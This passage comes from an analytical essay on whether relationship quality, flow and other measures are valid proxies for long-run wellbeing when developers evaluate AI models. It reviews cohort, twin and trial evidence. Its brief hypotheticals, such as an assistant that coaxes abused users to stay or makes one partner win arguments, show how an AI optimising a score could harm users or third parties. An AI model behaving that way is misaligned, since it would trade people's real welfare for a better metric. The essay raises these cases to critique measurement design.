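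The comparison with cholesterol also needs qualifying, because although cholesterol at 50 was the same among the men who aged well and those who aged badly, Science News lists high cholesterol among the influences that shortened men's lives before 65. All of the men were white Americans born between about 1918 and 1932. The study supports the view that marriage and later wellbeing are correlated over thirty years, which few other studies can show, but it is much weaker evidence that satisfaction with relationships is the best predictor of any outcome.

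### How strong the link is

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, better show how strong the link is. Proulx, Helms and Buehler (2007), in the *Journal of Marriage and Family*, combined 93 studies of marital quality and personal wellbeing. The average correlation was 0.37 when researchers measured both at the same time and 0.25 when they measured marital quality first and wellbeing later.

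A correlation of 0.25 means that someone whose marriage is one SD better than average will tend to have later wellbeing 0.25 SD above average. Marital quality then accounts for about 6% of the variance in later wellbeing. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 58% of people with better-than-average marriages will later have better-than-average wellbeing, compared with 50% if there were no link. A correlation of this size is useful for comparing large groups of users but barely helps predict how any one user will fare.

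*Marital quality and health* (Robles and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 126 articles on marital quality and physical health, covering more than 72,000 people. Average correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.21 across types of health outcome. For early death, the correlation was 0.11 across seven studies, though tests suggested that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Correlations of this size can still matter, and are about as large as those between health and diet or exercise. But typical follow-ups lasted only two to five years, and the link was weaker in studies with longer follow-up, which is a problem for a proxy meant to track wellbeing over decades.

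Confounding is a problem here too. None of the studies in the health review was an experiment. Half adjusted for no other factors, and only one or two in ten adjusted for health behaviours (such as smoking), which explained so much in the Harvard data.

Measuring marital quality first doesn't remove the problem, because wellbeing tends to persist. Suppose that marital quality and wellbeing correlate at 0.37 today, that today's wellbeing correlates at 0.68 with wellbeing in two years, and that the marriage has no further effect in between. Marital quality today will then correlate with wellbeing in two years at

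0.37 × 0.68 = 0.25,

which is the figure that Proulx and colleagues found. The correlation over time may therefore tell us little more than the correlation at one moment.

Proulx and colleagues also report that the link over time was stronger when wellbeing was the outcome than when marital quality was. They read this as support for theories in which marriage affects wellbeing. It is some support, but the same pattern would appear without any such effect if wellbeing were the more stable of the two, because an early measure of either would then predict later wellbeing better than later marital quality.

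Panel studies, which question the same people many times, allow a more useful comparison. We can split a person's relationship score at any time into her usual level and her current departure from it:

Q = m + d,

where Q is the score, m is her average over the whole study and d is how far she is above or below it now. A researcher can then ask separately whether people with a higher m have higher wellbeing, and whether a given person does better in the period after her own d rises. Differences in m reflect upbringing, temperament, income and everything else that separates one person from another. These cannot explain changes in d if they stay fixed, so each person serves as her own comparison.

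At least at first, an assistant can only change how far a person's relationship quality is from its usual level, so a developer should care mainly about whether her wellbeing improves when her relationship does. The pooled correlations in the meta-analyses mix this effect with differences between people, so they could be positive even if nobody's wellbeing improved when her relationship did. Comparing the same person at different times rules out many of the alternative explanations that remain after adjusting for a few background variables, but not all of them. For example, losing a job could lower both her relationship score and her mood.

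### Predicting which relationships improve

If changes matter more than levels, knowing what causes them would help. Joel and colleagues combined 43 datasets from 29 laboratories, covering 11,196 couples, in what is probably the most thorough attempt to predict relationship quality from questionnaires. Follow-up averaged 14 months. They used random forests, a machine-learning method that builds thousands of decision trees and tests their predictions on people whose data was not used to build them. The method can detect interactions, such as a trait that causes trouble only when both partners have it.

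The table shows the share of the differences in satisfaction that they could predict.

| What the model used | At the start | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own judgments of the relationship | 45% | up to 18% |
| Both partners' traits and circumstances | 21% | up to 12% |

No model predicted more than 5% of the differences in how satisfaction changed over the study, whichever variables it used. Neither the length of the study nor the age of the couples made a clear difference to this.

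The best predictors among people's judgments of their relationship were how committed they thought their partner was, how much they appreciated the partner, their sexual satisfaction, how satisfied they thought the partner was, and how often they fought. Some of these come close to restating the outcome. Someone who agrees with "I feel very lucky to have my partner in my life" has more or less said that she is satisfied. Joel and colleagues left trust, intimacy, love and passion out of their main models because these may be part of relationship quality itself. Even so, part of the 45% probably comes from people describing the same feeling twice.

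Among personal traits and states, the best predictors of relationship quality were satisfaction with life, negative emotion, depression, and anxiety or avoidance in close relationships. So wellbeing predicts relationship quality as well as the other way round, and Joel and colleagues think the influence probably runs both ways. A user's relationship score could therefore rise because an antidepressant had started to work.

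The failure to predict change does not mean that nothing changes relationships. Part of it will be noise in the measurements. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, meaning that 90% of the variation in scores is real, and people's scores at two times correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the difference between them is

(0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

Even a perfect predictor could then explain only half of the variation in measured change, though that is still far more than 5%. Much of the gap may come from events after the first questionnaire, such as an illness, a new job or an affair.

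Gordon and colleagues think that denser data from smartphones might eventually allow forecasts for particular couples, much as better observations did for the weather, though they aren't sure. They add that, unlike a weather forecast, a relationship forecast could change the outcome if the couple hears it. For now, a developer who sees a user's score fall after a conversation about her marriage can't reliably tell what the score would have been without it. To measure the assistant's effect, the developer would have to compare large groups of users randomly assigned to different versions of the assistant.

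### What couple programmes changed

Experiments on couples are better evidence of causation, and the United States government funded two very large ones in the 2000s. Both randomly assigned low-income couples either to a programme that offered courses in communication and handling conflict or to a control group.

Building Strong Families enrolled about 5,100 unmarried couples who were expecting a baby or had just had one. Mathematica, the research firm that evaluated the program, found no overall effect on relationship quality after 15 months or three years, but results varied widely by location. At 15 months, couples in the Oklahoma City program had better relationships than the control group, while couples in the Baltimore program were less likely than the control group to be together. Many couples never attended a session, so the trial measures the effect of offering relationship courses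 more than the effect of taking them.

Supporting Healthy Marriage worked with about 6,300 married couples and did somewhat better. After a year, the research organisation MDRC found that couples in the programme were slightly happier in their marriages, treated each other more warmly and reported less psychological abuse. The effects on relationship quality were roughly a tenth of a standard deviation and persisted at 30 months. The programme did not make couples more likely to stay married, but participants reported slightly less sadness and anxiety at one year.

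In one large experiment, a programme improved couples' relationships and slightly improved their wellbeing. Dividing the effect on distress by the effect on relationships would give the causal effect of relationship quality only if the programme helped people in no other way. But its staff also put couples in touch with other services, and help with finding childcare could easily make a parent less anxious without changing the marriage.

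The sizes raise the same doubt. Suppose that the whole of Proulx and colleagues' correlation over time is causal, so that each SD of relationship quality adds 0.25 SD of later wellbeing. A programme that raises relationship quality by 0.1 SD would then add

0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 SD.

A trial would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. Supporting Healthy Marriage had about a quarter as many but still found a difference in distress. This could have been luck. If not, either the programme also helped people in ways other than improving their relationships, or relationships matter more than the correlation implies.

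Building Strong Families is even weaker evidence on whether better relationships improve people's lives, since it did not improve relationships on average. Its results do suggest that relationships are hard to change on purpose. Couples in these programmes could spend dozens of hours with trained instructors, and the better result was an improvement of a tenth of an SD. If a few chats with an assistant seemed to raise relationship scores by much more than this, the developer should probably first suspect a measurement problem.

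### Leaving a harmful marriage

The discussion so far assumes that the person needs a better relationship. Suppose instead that a woman's husband controls her money and frightens her, and an assistant helps her see this, find a refuge and a lawyer, and leave safely. This may be the most valuable help it ever gives anyone. But if the developer sends her the Couples Satisfaction Index six months later, it can't measure that benefit, because she has no partner to rate.

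A user who leaves her partner no longer has a relationship score, and the obvious ways of handling the missing score all go wrong. Suppose 100 users are in harmful marriages, each with a score of 5 out of 21. Assistant A helps 40 of them leave, and the other 60 stay at 5. Assistant B persuades all 100 to be patient, and their scores rise to 7. If the developer leaves out people without a partner, A averages 5 and B averages 7. If he scores them as zero, A averages 3. Either way, he will train his model to be more like B.

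Now add 900 users with decent marriages, who score 16 whichever assistant they use. If the developer again leaves out people without a partner, A's average is

(900 × 16 + 60 × 5) / 960 = 15.3,

while B's is 15.1. A now wins, though neither assistant has done anything different. It wins because removing any below-average relationship raises the average of those that remain. An assistant that talked people out of ordinary marriages going through a bad year would gain in the same way. Medical researchers meet a similar problem when patients die before anyone can ask about their quality of life.

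The long-run studies don't show how such a woman is likely to fare. *Divorce and death* (2011) pooled 32 studies covering more than 6.5 million people and found that separated and divorced adults were more likely to die early than married ones. But she needs a comparison with women who stayed in marriages like hers, and most married people are not in such marriages. The review also lists selection as a possible explanation, since people in worse health may be more likely to divorce. Waldinger, in the talk transcribed by Amara, says that marriages with a lot of conflict and little affection are very bad for health, perhaps worse than divorce. The marriage measure in Vaillant and Mukamal's paper can't be used to test this, because it counts both a man who left a miserable marriage at 35 and a man who stayed in one until 50 as lacking a stable marriage.

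Satisfaction is also a poor indicator of abuse. In Joel and colleagues' data, measures of how much couples fought helped to predict relationship quality in 69% of tests, but measures of violence between partners did so in only 43%. Violence may have been rare in these samples, so it would explain little of the difference between couples even if it severely harmed the people it affected. Averaging satisfaction over all users would hide rare violence in the same way.

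A developer could avoid some of this by asking about all of a person's close relationships. The woman who left may be seeing her sister again and sleeping at a friend's house, and a broader questionnaire would record that. It would fit the wider definition of relationship quality better, though the evidence from marriages would support it less directly. The developer would also need to record separately whether people are safe, because a gain in friendship shouldn't offset a loss of safety.

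### The partner who never used the assistant

The assistant usually hears from only one person in a relationship. Suppose a man asks for help with arguments about housework, and the assistant makes him so persuasive that his girlfriend gives up and does it all. He feels that they get on better, so his relationship quality score rises by 0.3 SD, but her wellbeing falls by 0.4 SD. The developer records an improvement, although the couple together are worse off.

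One partner's answers about a relationship are a weak guide to how satisfied the other is. Joel and colleagues could explain 45% of the differences in people's satisfaction from their own reports, but only 15% from their partners' reports. One of the best predictors was how satisfied people believed their partner to be, and that belief can be wrong.

Couple researchers deal with this by questioning both partners, as did the two government trials. A developer could invite partners to answer, but many would refuse or never hear about it, and an abused user may be in danger if her husband learns what she has been discussing. The developer also can't simply add the two partners' scores together, because the husband of the woman who left may be much unhappier than before, and few people would see that as a fault in the advice she received. To deal with both cases, someone has to decide which of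 a partner's losses count, and that decision can't be made from questionnaire answers alone.

### A verdict on the four claims of validity

Relationship quality does best on construct validity if it is taken to mean only satisfaction with a current partner. Short questionnaires measure this well enough to compare thousands of couples. They do not measure whether a relationship is safe or fair, they provide little information about friendships and family, and they don't apply to single people.

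Relationship quality also predicts later wellbeing, though less well than its reputation suggests. The correlation is about 0.25, which is respectable for such a short measure, but most of the evidence covers years rather than decades. The Harvard finding that people quote most often is based on a different predictor from the one they describe.

Improving relationships probably improves later wellbeing for many people. It would be surprising if living with someone kind were no better than living with someone cruel. But there is no reliable estimate of how large the effect is. The correlations reflect too many other influences, and the experiments either failed to change relationships on average or changed them slightly along with other things.

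The case for treating relationship quality as a surrogate is much weaker. The two large trials are far too few to establish it, and neither involved an AI system. The score and people's wellbeing can also move in opposite directions, as with the woman who leaves and the partner who loses out, and an assistant that gives relationship advice will regularly encounter both cases. A developer could reasonably include relationship quality among several outcomes in a randomised trial, with separate questions for people who have left a partner, but would not be justified in treating a rise in the average score as a gain in long-run wellbeing.

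## Flow as a proxy

Lehman and Ngo's other example of a short-term proxy was time spent in flow. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi introduced the idea in *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety* (1975), which drew on people's accounts of activities they did for their own sake. Flow avoids one weakness of relationship quality, because a person can experience it without a partner. An assistant that helps with work or hobbies can also affect flow quite directly.

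### What flow is

*Flow Experiences Across Adulthood* (Tse, Nakamura and Csikszentmihalyi, 2022) names three conditions that make flow more likely: clear goals that are close at hand, immediate and unambiguous feedback, and challenges that match the person's skills. A cellist working on a hard passage has all three, since she knows which notes she wants, hears at once whether she played them, and can almost play the passage.

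They also list six features of the state itself. The person concentrates completely, feels that action and awareness have merged, has a strong sense of control, stops being self-conscious, loses track of time, and finds the activity rewarding in itself.

The theory also explains why flow might matter after the practice session ends. As the cellist improves, the passage starts to bore her, so she picks a harder one. If it is too hard, she becomes anxious and practises until her skill catches up. Flow keeps her in this cycle, and over the years she becomes a much better player. On this account, much of the long-run benefit comes from the skill she builds.

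Flow differs from several things that are easier to record. Time on task is a poor substitute, because someone can spend four hours on a tax return without being absorbed in it. Engagement with a product is no better, because a person may open an app forty times a day and never concentrate on it. Csikszentmihalyi also separated flow from pleasure, a word he used only for satisfying bodily needs such as hunger and tiredness. Abuhamdeh (2020), in *Investigating the “Flow” Experience*, gives the example of an artist who paints all night without food or rest, and who may enjoy himself enormously without having pleasure in Csikszentmihalyi's sense.

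### How researchers measure it

Of the common methods, only experience sampling estimates how much time people spend in flow. A phone or pager prompts people at random moments to report what they are doing and how it feels. A popular scoring method counts a moment as flow if the person rates both its challenge and their own skill above their personal average.

Abuhamdeh objects that counting a moment as flow when challenge and skill are both above a person's average records the conditions for flow, not the experience. This method also largely determines in advance how much flow it will find. If challenge and skill vary independently and symmetrically around a person's averages, a quarter of her moments will count as flow, although Csikszentmihalyi described the state as rare. If a developer recalculated each user's averages every year, the share could stay near a quarter even if an assistant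 had made everyone's work far more absorbing.

Asking users directly whether they are absorbed avoids this, but the prompt interrupts their absorption, and a week of prompts gives only a rough estimate for one person. Suppose a user spends 10 of her 112 waking hours a week in flow and her phone prompts her seven times a day. On average, four or five of the 49 prompts will arrive while she is in flow, with a standard deviation of about two, so the estimate of her weekly hours has a standard error of about 4.6. That would be adequate for an average over thousands of users, but not for judging whether the assistant helped her.

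Another method is to question people about a single activity soon after it ends. The Flow State Scale, for example, includes items on the experience ("I had total concentration") and on its conditions ("my goals were clearly defined"), and researchers usually average them. Someone with very clear goals and a wandering mind can therefore get a middling score. The scale also doesn't measure how often she does the activity. *A critique of the Dispositional Flow Scale-2 (DFS-2) and Flow State Scale-2* cites studies in which some supposed features of flow, such as losing track of time, had weak support among music students and athletes.

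The easiest approach is to ask people how often they generally experience flow, a tendency psychologists call flow proneness. Their answers rely on memory and partly reflect temperament. Earlier twin research estimated that genetic differences account for about 30% of the variation in flow proneness between people. Averaging scores across work, chores and leisure can also give the same result for someone absorbed only in playing the cello and someone mildly absorbed in everything.

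Studies differ in what they count as flow. Abuhamdeh reviewed 42 studies from a five-year period and found 24 ways of measuring flow, and 17 of the studies left out enjoyment. Most treated flow as a matter of degree, whereas Csikszentmihalyi described a state that people are either in or not in. Abuhamdeh thinks that "low flow" makes no more sense than "mild rage", and that much of this research concerns ordinary involvement in a task. A developer therefore can't assume that a finding about one measure of flow will hold for another.

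### What flow forecasts

People who report more flow generally report higher wellbeing. *A Scoping Review of Flow Research* describes links with life satisfaction, happiness and job satisfaction, and a diary study in which absorption and enjoyment were associated with more energy after work. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Antecedents and outcomes of work-related flow*, pooled results from 60,110 people and found that flow was related to job and personal outcomes. They conclude that flow is worth pursuing in the long run, despite short-run side effects such as risk-taking. But, as with marital quality, pooled correlations alone can't establish a long-run benefit.

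*Flow in the time of COVID-19*, a survey of people quarantined in China early in the pandemic, shows how hard these correlations are to interpret. Longer quarantines were associated with more depressive symptoms among people who reported little flow (a standardised coefficient of 0.16), but hardly at all among those who reported a lot (0.02). Absorbing activities may have protected the latter group, but reverse causation is also possible.

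Panel studies can help separate these explanations by testing whether flow at one time predicts a change in something else later. Florida Tech's *Flow and Well-Being* cites one such study of university students, by Yanhui Mao and colleagues (2024), which concluded that flow fosters wellbeing through resilience. A longer panel study was less encouraging, though it looked at a different outcome, the use of personal strengths. Ignjatovic (2020), in *Investigating flow at work and vital engagement of working adults*, surveyed staff at an Australian school five times over three years, starting with 327 people. Staff who had more flow also used their strengths more at the time, but neither predicted the other at the next survey, and the best predictor of later flow was earlier flow.

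### The Swedish twins

The strongest evidence comes from Sweden. *Can flow proneness be protective against mental and cardiovascular health problems?* (Gaston, Ullén and colleagues, 2024) linked a survey of 9,361 twins to national patient registers. The twins, whose average age was 40, answered questions about flow and personality in 2012 and 2013. The registers gave the dates of their diagnoses up to January 2017.

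The table shows how much lower the risk of a diagnosis was for each extra point of flow proneness.

| Comparison | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| All twins | 16% | 16% |
| All twins, adjusted for neuroticism | 6% | 5% |
| Diagnoses after 2012 only | 16% | 16% |
| Diagnoses after 2012 only, adjusted for neuroticism | 7% | 7% |
| Within identical pairs | 16% | 13% |
| Within identical pairs, adjusted for neuroticism | 13% | 10% (not statistically significant) |

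Flow scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If the link is equally strong across the scale, someone who scored one standard deviation above average had a 43% lower risk of a depression diagnosis than someone with an average score, or 18% lower after adjusting for neuroticism.

Neuroticism, a tendency towards worry, irritability and low mood, correlated at −0.42 with flow proneness. People who score high on it get absorbed less often and are also more likely to become depressed, so it explains much of the raw association. After adjusting for neuroticism, the links with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, stress disorders and heart disease were no longer statistically significant. But the adjustment may also remove some of flow's real effect, because a life with little flow could make people more anxious and so raise their neuroticism scores.

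Identical twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, so comparing them removes these sources of confounding. The twin with more flow still had a lower risk of depression. After adjusting for neuroticism, each additional point of flow was associated with a 13% lower risk, but the margin of error ran from 1% to 24% because only 96 pairs contributed. Something that happened to only one twin, such as a bad job or an illness, could also have affected both that twin's flow and their depression.

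Timing is a further problem, because most of the depression diagnoses in the main analysis came before anyone measured flow. The registers go back decades, and only 126 of the 498 people with a diagnosis received their first one after 2012. Gaston and colleagues repeated the whole-sample analysis with only the later diagnoses, and the results barely changed. But they did not repeat it within identical pairs, where too few later cases would have remained, so no single analysis removes both family factors and earlier diagnoses. They also note that mild, undiagnosed depression could have reduced flow before the survey and led to a diagnosis afterwards.

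The longest follow-up from a measurement of flow to a later health or wellbeing outcome therefore seems to be about four years. The outcome was also narrow. About 5% of the twins had a depression diagnosis, and we can't tell from the registers whether the other 95% were living well.

Tse and colleagues followed workers for longer but studied how flow itself changes with age. They used surveys of 1,162 American workers about ten years apart. Average flow at work did not change detectably, and the standard deviation of individual changes was only 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Three of the five questions asked how much control people had over their tasks and time, so this stability may partly reflect people staying in similar jobs. If flow is this stable, it could be useful for forecasting but hard for an assistant to change.

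No trial seems to have raised people's flow and then tracked how their lives went. Longaretti, Chéron and Zarka (2025) reviewed randomised trials of whether mindfulness training increases flow in healthy people. The review's preprint, *Unlocking Flow Through Mindfulness*, accepted programmes as short as a week. Flow was the outcome in these trials, so they test whether it can change, not what a change leads to. Longer follow-up would not fully settle whether flow itself improves lives, because mindfulness training, like the couple programmes, may help people in other ways. Gaston and colleagues say that nobody knows how malleable flow is, or whether increasing it would improve health.

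### Ten hours at the cello, ten at the slot machine

Suppose two people each spend ten hours a week deeply absorbed, one practising the cello and the other playing a slot machine. A proxy that counts only hours in flow would give them the same score.

Gambling researchers call the second kind of absorption "dark flow". *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* (Kruger, Dixon and colleagues, 2021) describes it as pleasurable but maladaptive. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Stange and colleagues, 2017) analysed data from 136 regular players recruited at a casino in Ontario. Each played 250 spins on each of two simulated games. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and paid back 92.4% of the money bet, but one placed the whole bet on a single line of symbols and the other spread it over 20 lines.

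The 20-line game often returned part of the bet, say 15 cents out of 20, and played the sounds and animations of a win. Players came out ahead on only 33 of the 250 spins, but the game played these effects on 82. A hidden sensor showed that players pressed the button about as hard after these disguised losses as after small wins, and harder than after plain losses. About three quarters of them preferred the 20-line game.

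After each game, players rated five statements about flow, such as "I forgot everything around me" and "I lost track of time". In the 20-line game, flow scores correlated at 0.57 with the severity of gambling problems and at 0.51 with symptoms of depression. Enjoyment was almost unrelated to gambling problems (0.09), so players with worse gambling problems were more absorbed without having noticeably more fun. The researchers deliberately recruited many problem gamblers, which probably made the correlations larger than they would be among ordinary players. A single session also can't show what caused what.

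Even so, the Swedish twins with more flow had less depression, whereas the casino gamblers with more flow had more. Researchers propose much the same mechanism for both findings. Gaston and colleagues suggest that flow may protect people by interrupting rumination. Dixon and colleagues think this relief draws some depressed people to slot machines, and some gamblers told them that playing was the only time they didn't think about the sadness in their lives.

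A defender of the proxy can reasonably object that the gambler isn't really in flow. No skill affects where the reels stop, so the challenge has no skill to match, and the five statements cover absorption but not skill or enjoyment. A stricter questionnaire would probably exclude many slot players, but not every harmful case. Dixon and colleagues adapted the term "dark flow" from a study of dependence among big-wave surfers, whose sport demands great skill. Video games can also offer real challenges, quick feedback and growing mastery to someone who is failing his degree because of them. Csikszentmihalyi warned that flow could be addictive, and that the self can become "captive of a certain kind of order".

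The cellist and the gambler differ most in what their ten hours produce. After some years, she can play music she once couldn't, and perhaps has friends in a quartet. At 20 cents a spin and ten spins a minute, he loses an average of $91 a week, or about $4,700 a year. But knowing the activity isn't enough to judge its effect on wellbeing. A cellist who practises through a wrist injury, or while her children wait for dinner, may be worse off for it, and an occasional gambler may not mind what he loses. A developer would need to know what the absorption produces and what it displaces, which a count of hours in flow doesn't measure.

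### Flow in work with AI

Most of the recent research on flow with AI concerns programmers. *Good Vibrations?* (2025) is a qualitative study of "vibe coding", in which people build software largely by telling an AI model what they want. The researchers had not planned to study flow, but developers kept describing it, along with joy. The paper also cites earlier studies in which developers were more likely to experience flow when they used generative AI. People who take up vibe coding early may be the ones who enjoy it most, so these accounts probably overstate how common flow is.

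*Two's a Crowd* (2026) studied developers with ADHD, most of whom liked working with AI. Those who did generally described it as a programming partner that helped them stay in flow for long, uninterrupted periods. One participant found it a burden to work without a person to check the result, because any failure was then "all on me". Some felt overloaded when a human partner handed work to AI agents without explaining what was happening. So an assistant might help one programmer stay in flow longer while breaking a colleague's concentration, and a survey of only the user would miss the effect on the colleague.

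Other researchers think flow may need a new description. *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025) uses the term "distributed flow" for absorption that arises from a person's intentions and an AI's abilities together, and describes AI's effects on flow as complex. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) examines how programmers enter flow and how this relates to their sense of progress. *The Comparative Trap* (2026) hypothesises that fear of missing out pushes people into flow with generative AI, and that flow reached this way weakens self-control and leads to problematic use. It cites research that found a similar pattern in gaming and social media.

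These studies concern people's experience while they use AI, and the tools are too new for anyone to know what that experience predicts over decades. Older findings about flow may not carry over either, because in Csikszentmihalyi's theory the person's own skill has to rise to meet the challenge. A programmer who describes a feature and watches it appear has a clear goal, quick feedback and a sense of control, but the AI may have supplied most of the skill. She could report as much flow as someone who wrote the code without AI and learn much less.

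*From happiness to meaning*, a review of research in positive psychology, notes that digital systems can adjust challenge and feedback as a person uses them. Lehman and Ngo's essay in The Gradient suggests measuring whether a model understands the limits of a user's skill and whether it automates tasks selectively. An assistant with both abilities could leave a programmer the part of the job she can almost do and take over the rest. A developer could check whether this worked by asking her to do a similar task alone a few weeks later. Without such a check, a rise in flow might only mean that the assistant had learned to keep her absorbed.

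### How flow fares on the four claims

Flow has weaker construct validity than relationship quality. Individual questionnaires can be reliable, but researchers define flow in so many ways that a high score may reflect joy, concentration, clear goals or freedom at work. A developer would do best to ask about absorption and enjoyment separately, and to record the activity.

There is moderate evidence that flow proneness, a general tendency to experience flow, predicts a lower risk of depression over about four years, and weaker evidence that it does so for anxiety. The association is modest after controlling for neuroticism. How well flow proneness predicts other aspects of wellbeing, or any outcome over decades, is unknown. The evidence concerns this general tendency, but a developer would probably measure flow in the tasks people do with an assistant.

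Flow plausibly improves later wellbeing, and the comparison of identical twins is better evidence for this than most correlations. But no one has tested flow in trials comparable to the large trials of couple programmes, so there is not even a rough experimental estimate of the effect.

Nobody has shown that flow is a surrogate for long-run wellbeing, and the slot machine is a specific reason to doubt it. If an assistant adds two hours of flow a week, the later effect could be positive or negative, depending on which activity produces the flow. Recording the activity would help, but the programmer who learns and the one who only watches may both write "coding". For now, time in flow is more useful for describing how people experience an assistant than for estimating whether it improves their lives.

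## Other candidate measures and how they compare

Relationship quality and flow each cover only part of a life. Researchers have five broader measures that are also plausible proxies: life satisfaction, everyday mood, need satisfaction, purpose in life and loneliness. *Pathways to Well-Being in Later Life*, a study of Australian baby boomers, separates emotional wellbeing (how people feel) from evaluative wellbeing (what they think of their life as a whole) and eudaimonic wellbeing (whether they feel they are fulfilling their potential and living by their values). Mood is part of emotional wellbeing, and life satisfaction is part of evaluative wellbeing. Purpose and need satisfaction are closest to eudaimonic wellbeing, while loneliness is a feeling about one's relationships.

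### What the questionnaires ask

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, with plans to repeat it every year for five years. The survey measures life satisfaction by asking "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" on a scale from 0 to 10. An older alternative, Cantril's ladder, asks people to place their life between the worst and the best they can imagine. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (2026) reports different results for the two measures in the same survey, so they are not interchangeable.

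The longer Satisfaction with Life Scale has five statements, including "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". A few good months with an assistant can hardly change someone's answer to that statement, because it covers their whole past. This makes the scale hard to inflate but slow to reflect real improvement.

Everyday mood is how good or bad people feel as they go about their day. Researchers can prompt people at random moments, as they do for flow, or ask a general question such as "In general, how happy or unhappy do you usually feel?" The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being*, a set of guidelines for AI that responds to emotion, advises developers to measure emotions days or weeks after someone uses a product, because the immediate and later effects may differ. It also warns that unpleasant feelings aren't always bad for people, as when they pay to be frightened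 by horror films.

Need satisfaction covers autonomy, competence and connection to others. Researchers might measure autonomy by asking people whether they feel free to decide how to live. The statement "I've been dealing with problems well", from the Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale, comes close to measuring competence.

Purpose is the sense that one's life has direction and that what one does matters. The Global Flourishing Study asks people how far they agree with "I understand my purpose in life". For loneliness, the simplest question is how often someone feels lonely. The same survey measures the opposite of loneliness with the statement "My relationships are as satisfying as I would want them to be". Unlike a couples questionnaire, this statement also works for a woman who has left a frightening husband.

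### Predicting adult life from childhood

To validate a proxy over decades, researchers have to record it when people are young and separately measure how their lives are going later. Layard, Clark and colleagues did this in *What predicts a successful life?* (2014), using data from the British Cohort Study, which follows people born in one week of March 1970. When the children were 5, 10 and 16, the study recorded their intellectual performance, and their mothers answered questions about the children's emotional health, such as worry, fearfulness and poor sleep, and conduct, such as fighting and lying. At 16, the children also answered questions about their own emotional health. Of the participants, 8,868 rated at age 34 how satisfied they were with the way their lives had turned out.

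Emotional health was the best childhood predictor of life satisfaction at 34. Children one SD above average in emotional health across the three ages had life satisfaction about 0.17 SD higher, after adjustment for conduct, intellectual performance and family background. The figure was 0.09 SD for good conduct and 0.05 SD for intellectual performance.

The table shows how much of the difference between adults Layard and colleagues could predict from what was known at each age.

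| Information used | Life satisfaction at 34 | Educational achievement by 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Family background only | 1.8% | 17.6% |
| Up to age 5 | 2.2% | 17.6% |
| Up to age 10 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Up to age 16 | 7.1% | 37.6% |

Taken together, everything known about people at 16 predicts their life satisfaction 18 years later with a correlation of about 0.27. That is slightly higher than the 0.25 correlation between marital quality and later wellbeing, which covers a much shorter gap. But 93% of the differences in life satisfaction remained unexplained. Some of this is measurement error, but much of it probably reflects what happened to people after 16.

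Layard and colleagues say their model is better described as predictive than causal. It has no genetic data, for example, so an inherited tendency to worry could lower both childhood emotional health and adult satisfaction. They nevertheless suggest using models of this kind to project the later effects of programmes that researchers have only followed briefly. If a programme raised children's emotional health by 0.2 SD throughout childhood, the projection would be

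0.2 × 0.174 = 0.035 SD

of life satisfaction at 34. This is the same reasoning as the surrogate index, and it needs the same assumptions.

Only emotional health predicted adult life satisfaction in the same direction in both the 1970 cohort and an older British one. *Prospective associations between adolescent mental health problems and positive mental wellbeing* (Nishida, Richards and Stafford, 2016) compared teachers' ratings of children born in 1946, made when they were 13 and 15, with the life satisfaction of 1,561 of them at 60 to 64. Emotional problems again predicted lower satisfaction, but the coefficient was only about −0.07. Conduct problems did not predict it. Children with higher cognitive ability were slightly less satisfied as adults, whereas in the 1970 cohort they were slightly more satisfied.

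Even that link shrank to −0.04 and was no longer statistically significant once Nishida and colleagues adjusted for people's anxiety and depression in their sixties. Teenage emotional problems could still have a lasting effect. Anxious teenagers may become anxious adults and be less satisfied for that reason, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect. The sample is also unrepresentative, because people who had more problems in adolescence were more likely to be missing from it.

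These studies are valuable because someone recorded the children's problems at the time. Asking adults to recall their childhood, as the first wave of the Global Flourishing Study did, is much quicker, but people who are unhappy now may remember their early years as worse than they were.

For a developer, the main limitation is that life satisfaction is the outcome in both cohorts. The cohorts provide evidence that emotional health predicts life satisfaction, but not that life satisfaction predicts anything later. The case for using life satisfaction as a proxy is that it is already close to the target. A developer who wants people to be satisfied with their lives in 2045 can ask how satisfied they are now, though this assumes that any improvement will last.

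The 1970 cohort offers better support for a measure of negative mood. At 26, participants answered 24 yes-or-no questions about feelings such as worry, irritation and depression. Their answers predicted life satisfaction eight years later with a coefficient of 0.20, the largest of any adult measure in the model, compared with 0.06 for income and 0.12 for having a partner. But the questions also covered tiredness and psychosomatic symptoms, so they do not measure mood alone.

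### Do happy people live longer?

Researchers often validate wellbeing measures against survival, because deaths are easy to count and registers record them for decades. Several studies have reported that happier people live longer, and researchers have proposed that happiness affects stress hormones or the immune system. Illness could also explain the link, since it can make people unhappy and kill them.

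*Does happiness itself directly affect mortality?* (Liu, Floud and colleagues, 2016) used data from the Million Women Study, which recruited British women through breast screening. Three years after joining, the women were asked "How often do you feel happy?". The main analysis excluded women who already had heart disease, stroke, cancer or chronic lung disease. The remaining 719,671 women had a median age of 59, and 31,531 of them died over about ten years.

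After adjustment for age alone, the women who were happy only sometimes, rarely or never had a death rate 29% higher than those who were happy most of the time. This reproduced the favourable finding. Adjusting for lifestyle and social circumstances, such as smoking and deprivation, cut the difference to 14%. Adjusting for how the women rated their own health had the largest effect, reducing the difference to 2%. With every adjustment included, the unhappy women's death rate was 2% lower, with a margin of error from 6% lower to 1% higher. That is consistent with no difference, and the margin is narrow enough that the study could have detected even a small harm from unhappiness.

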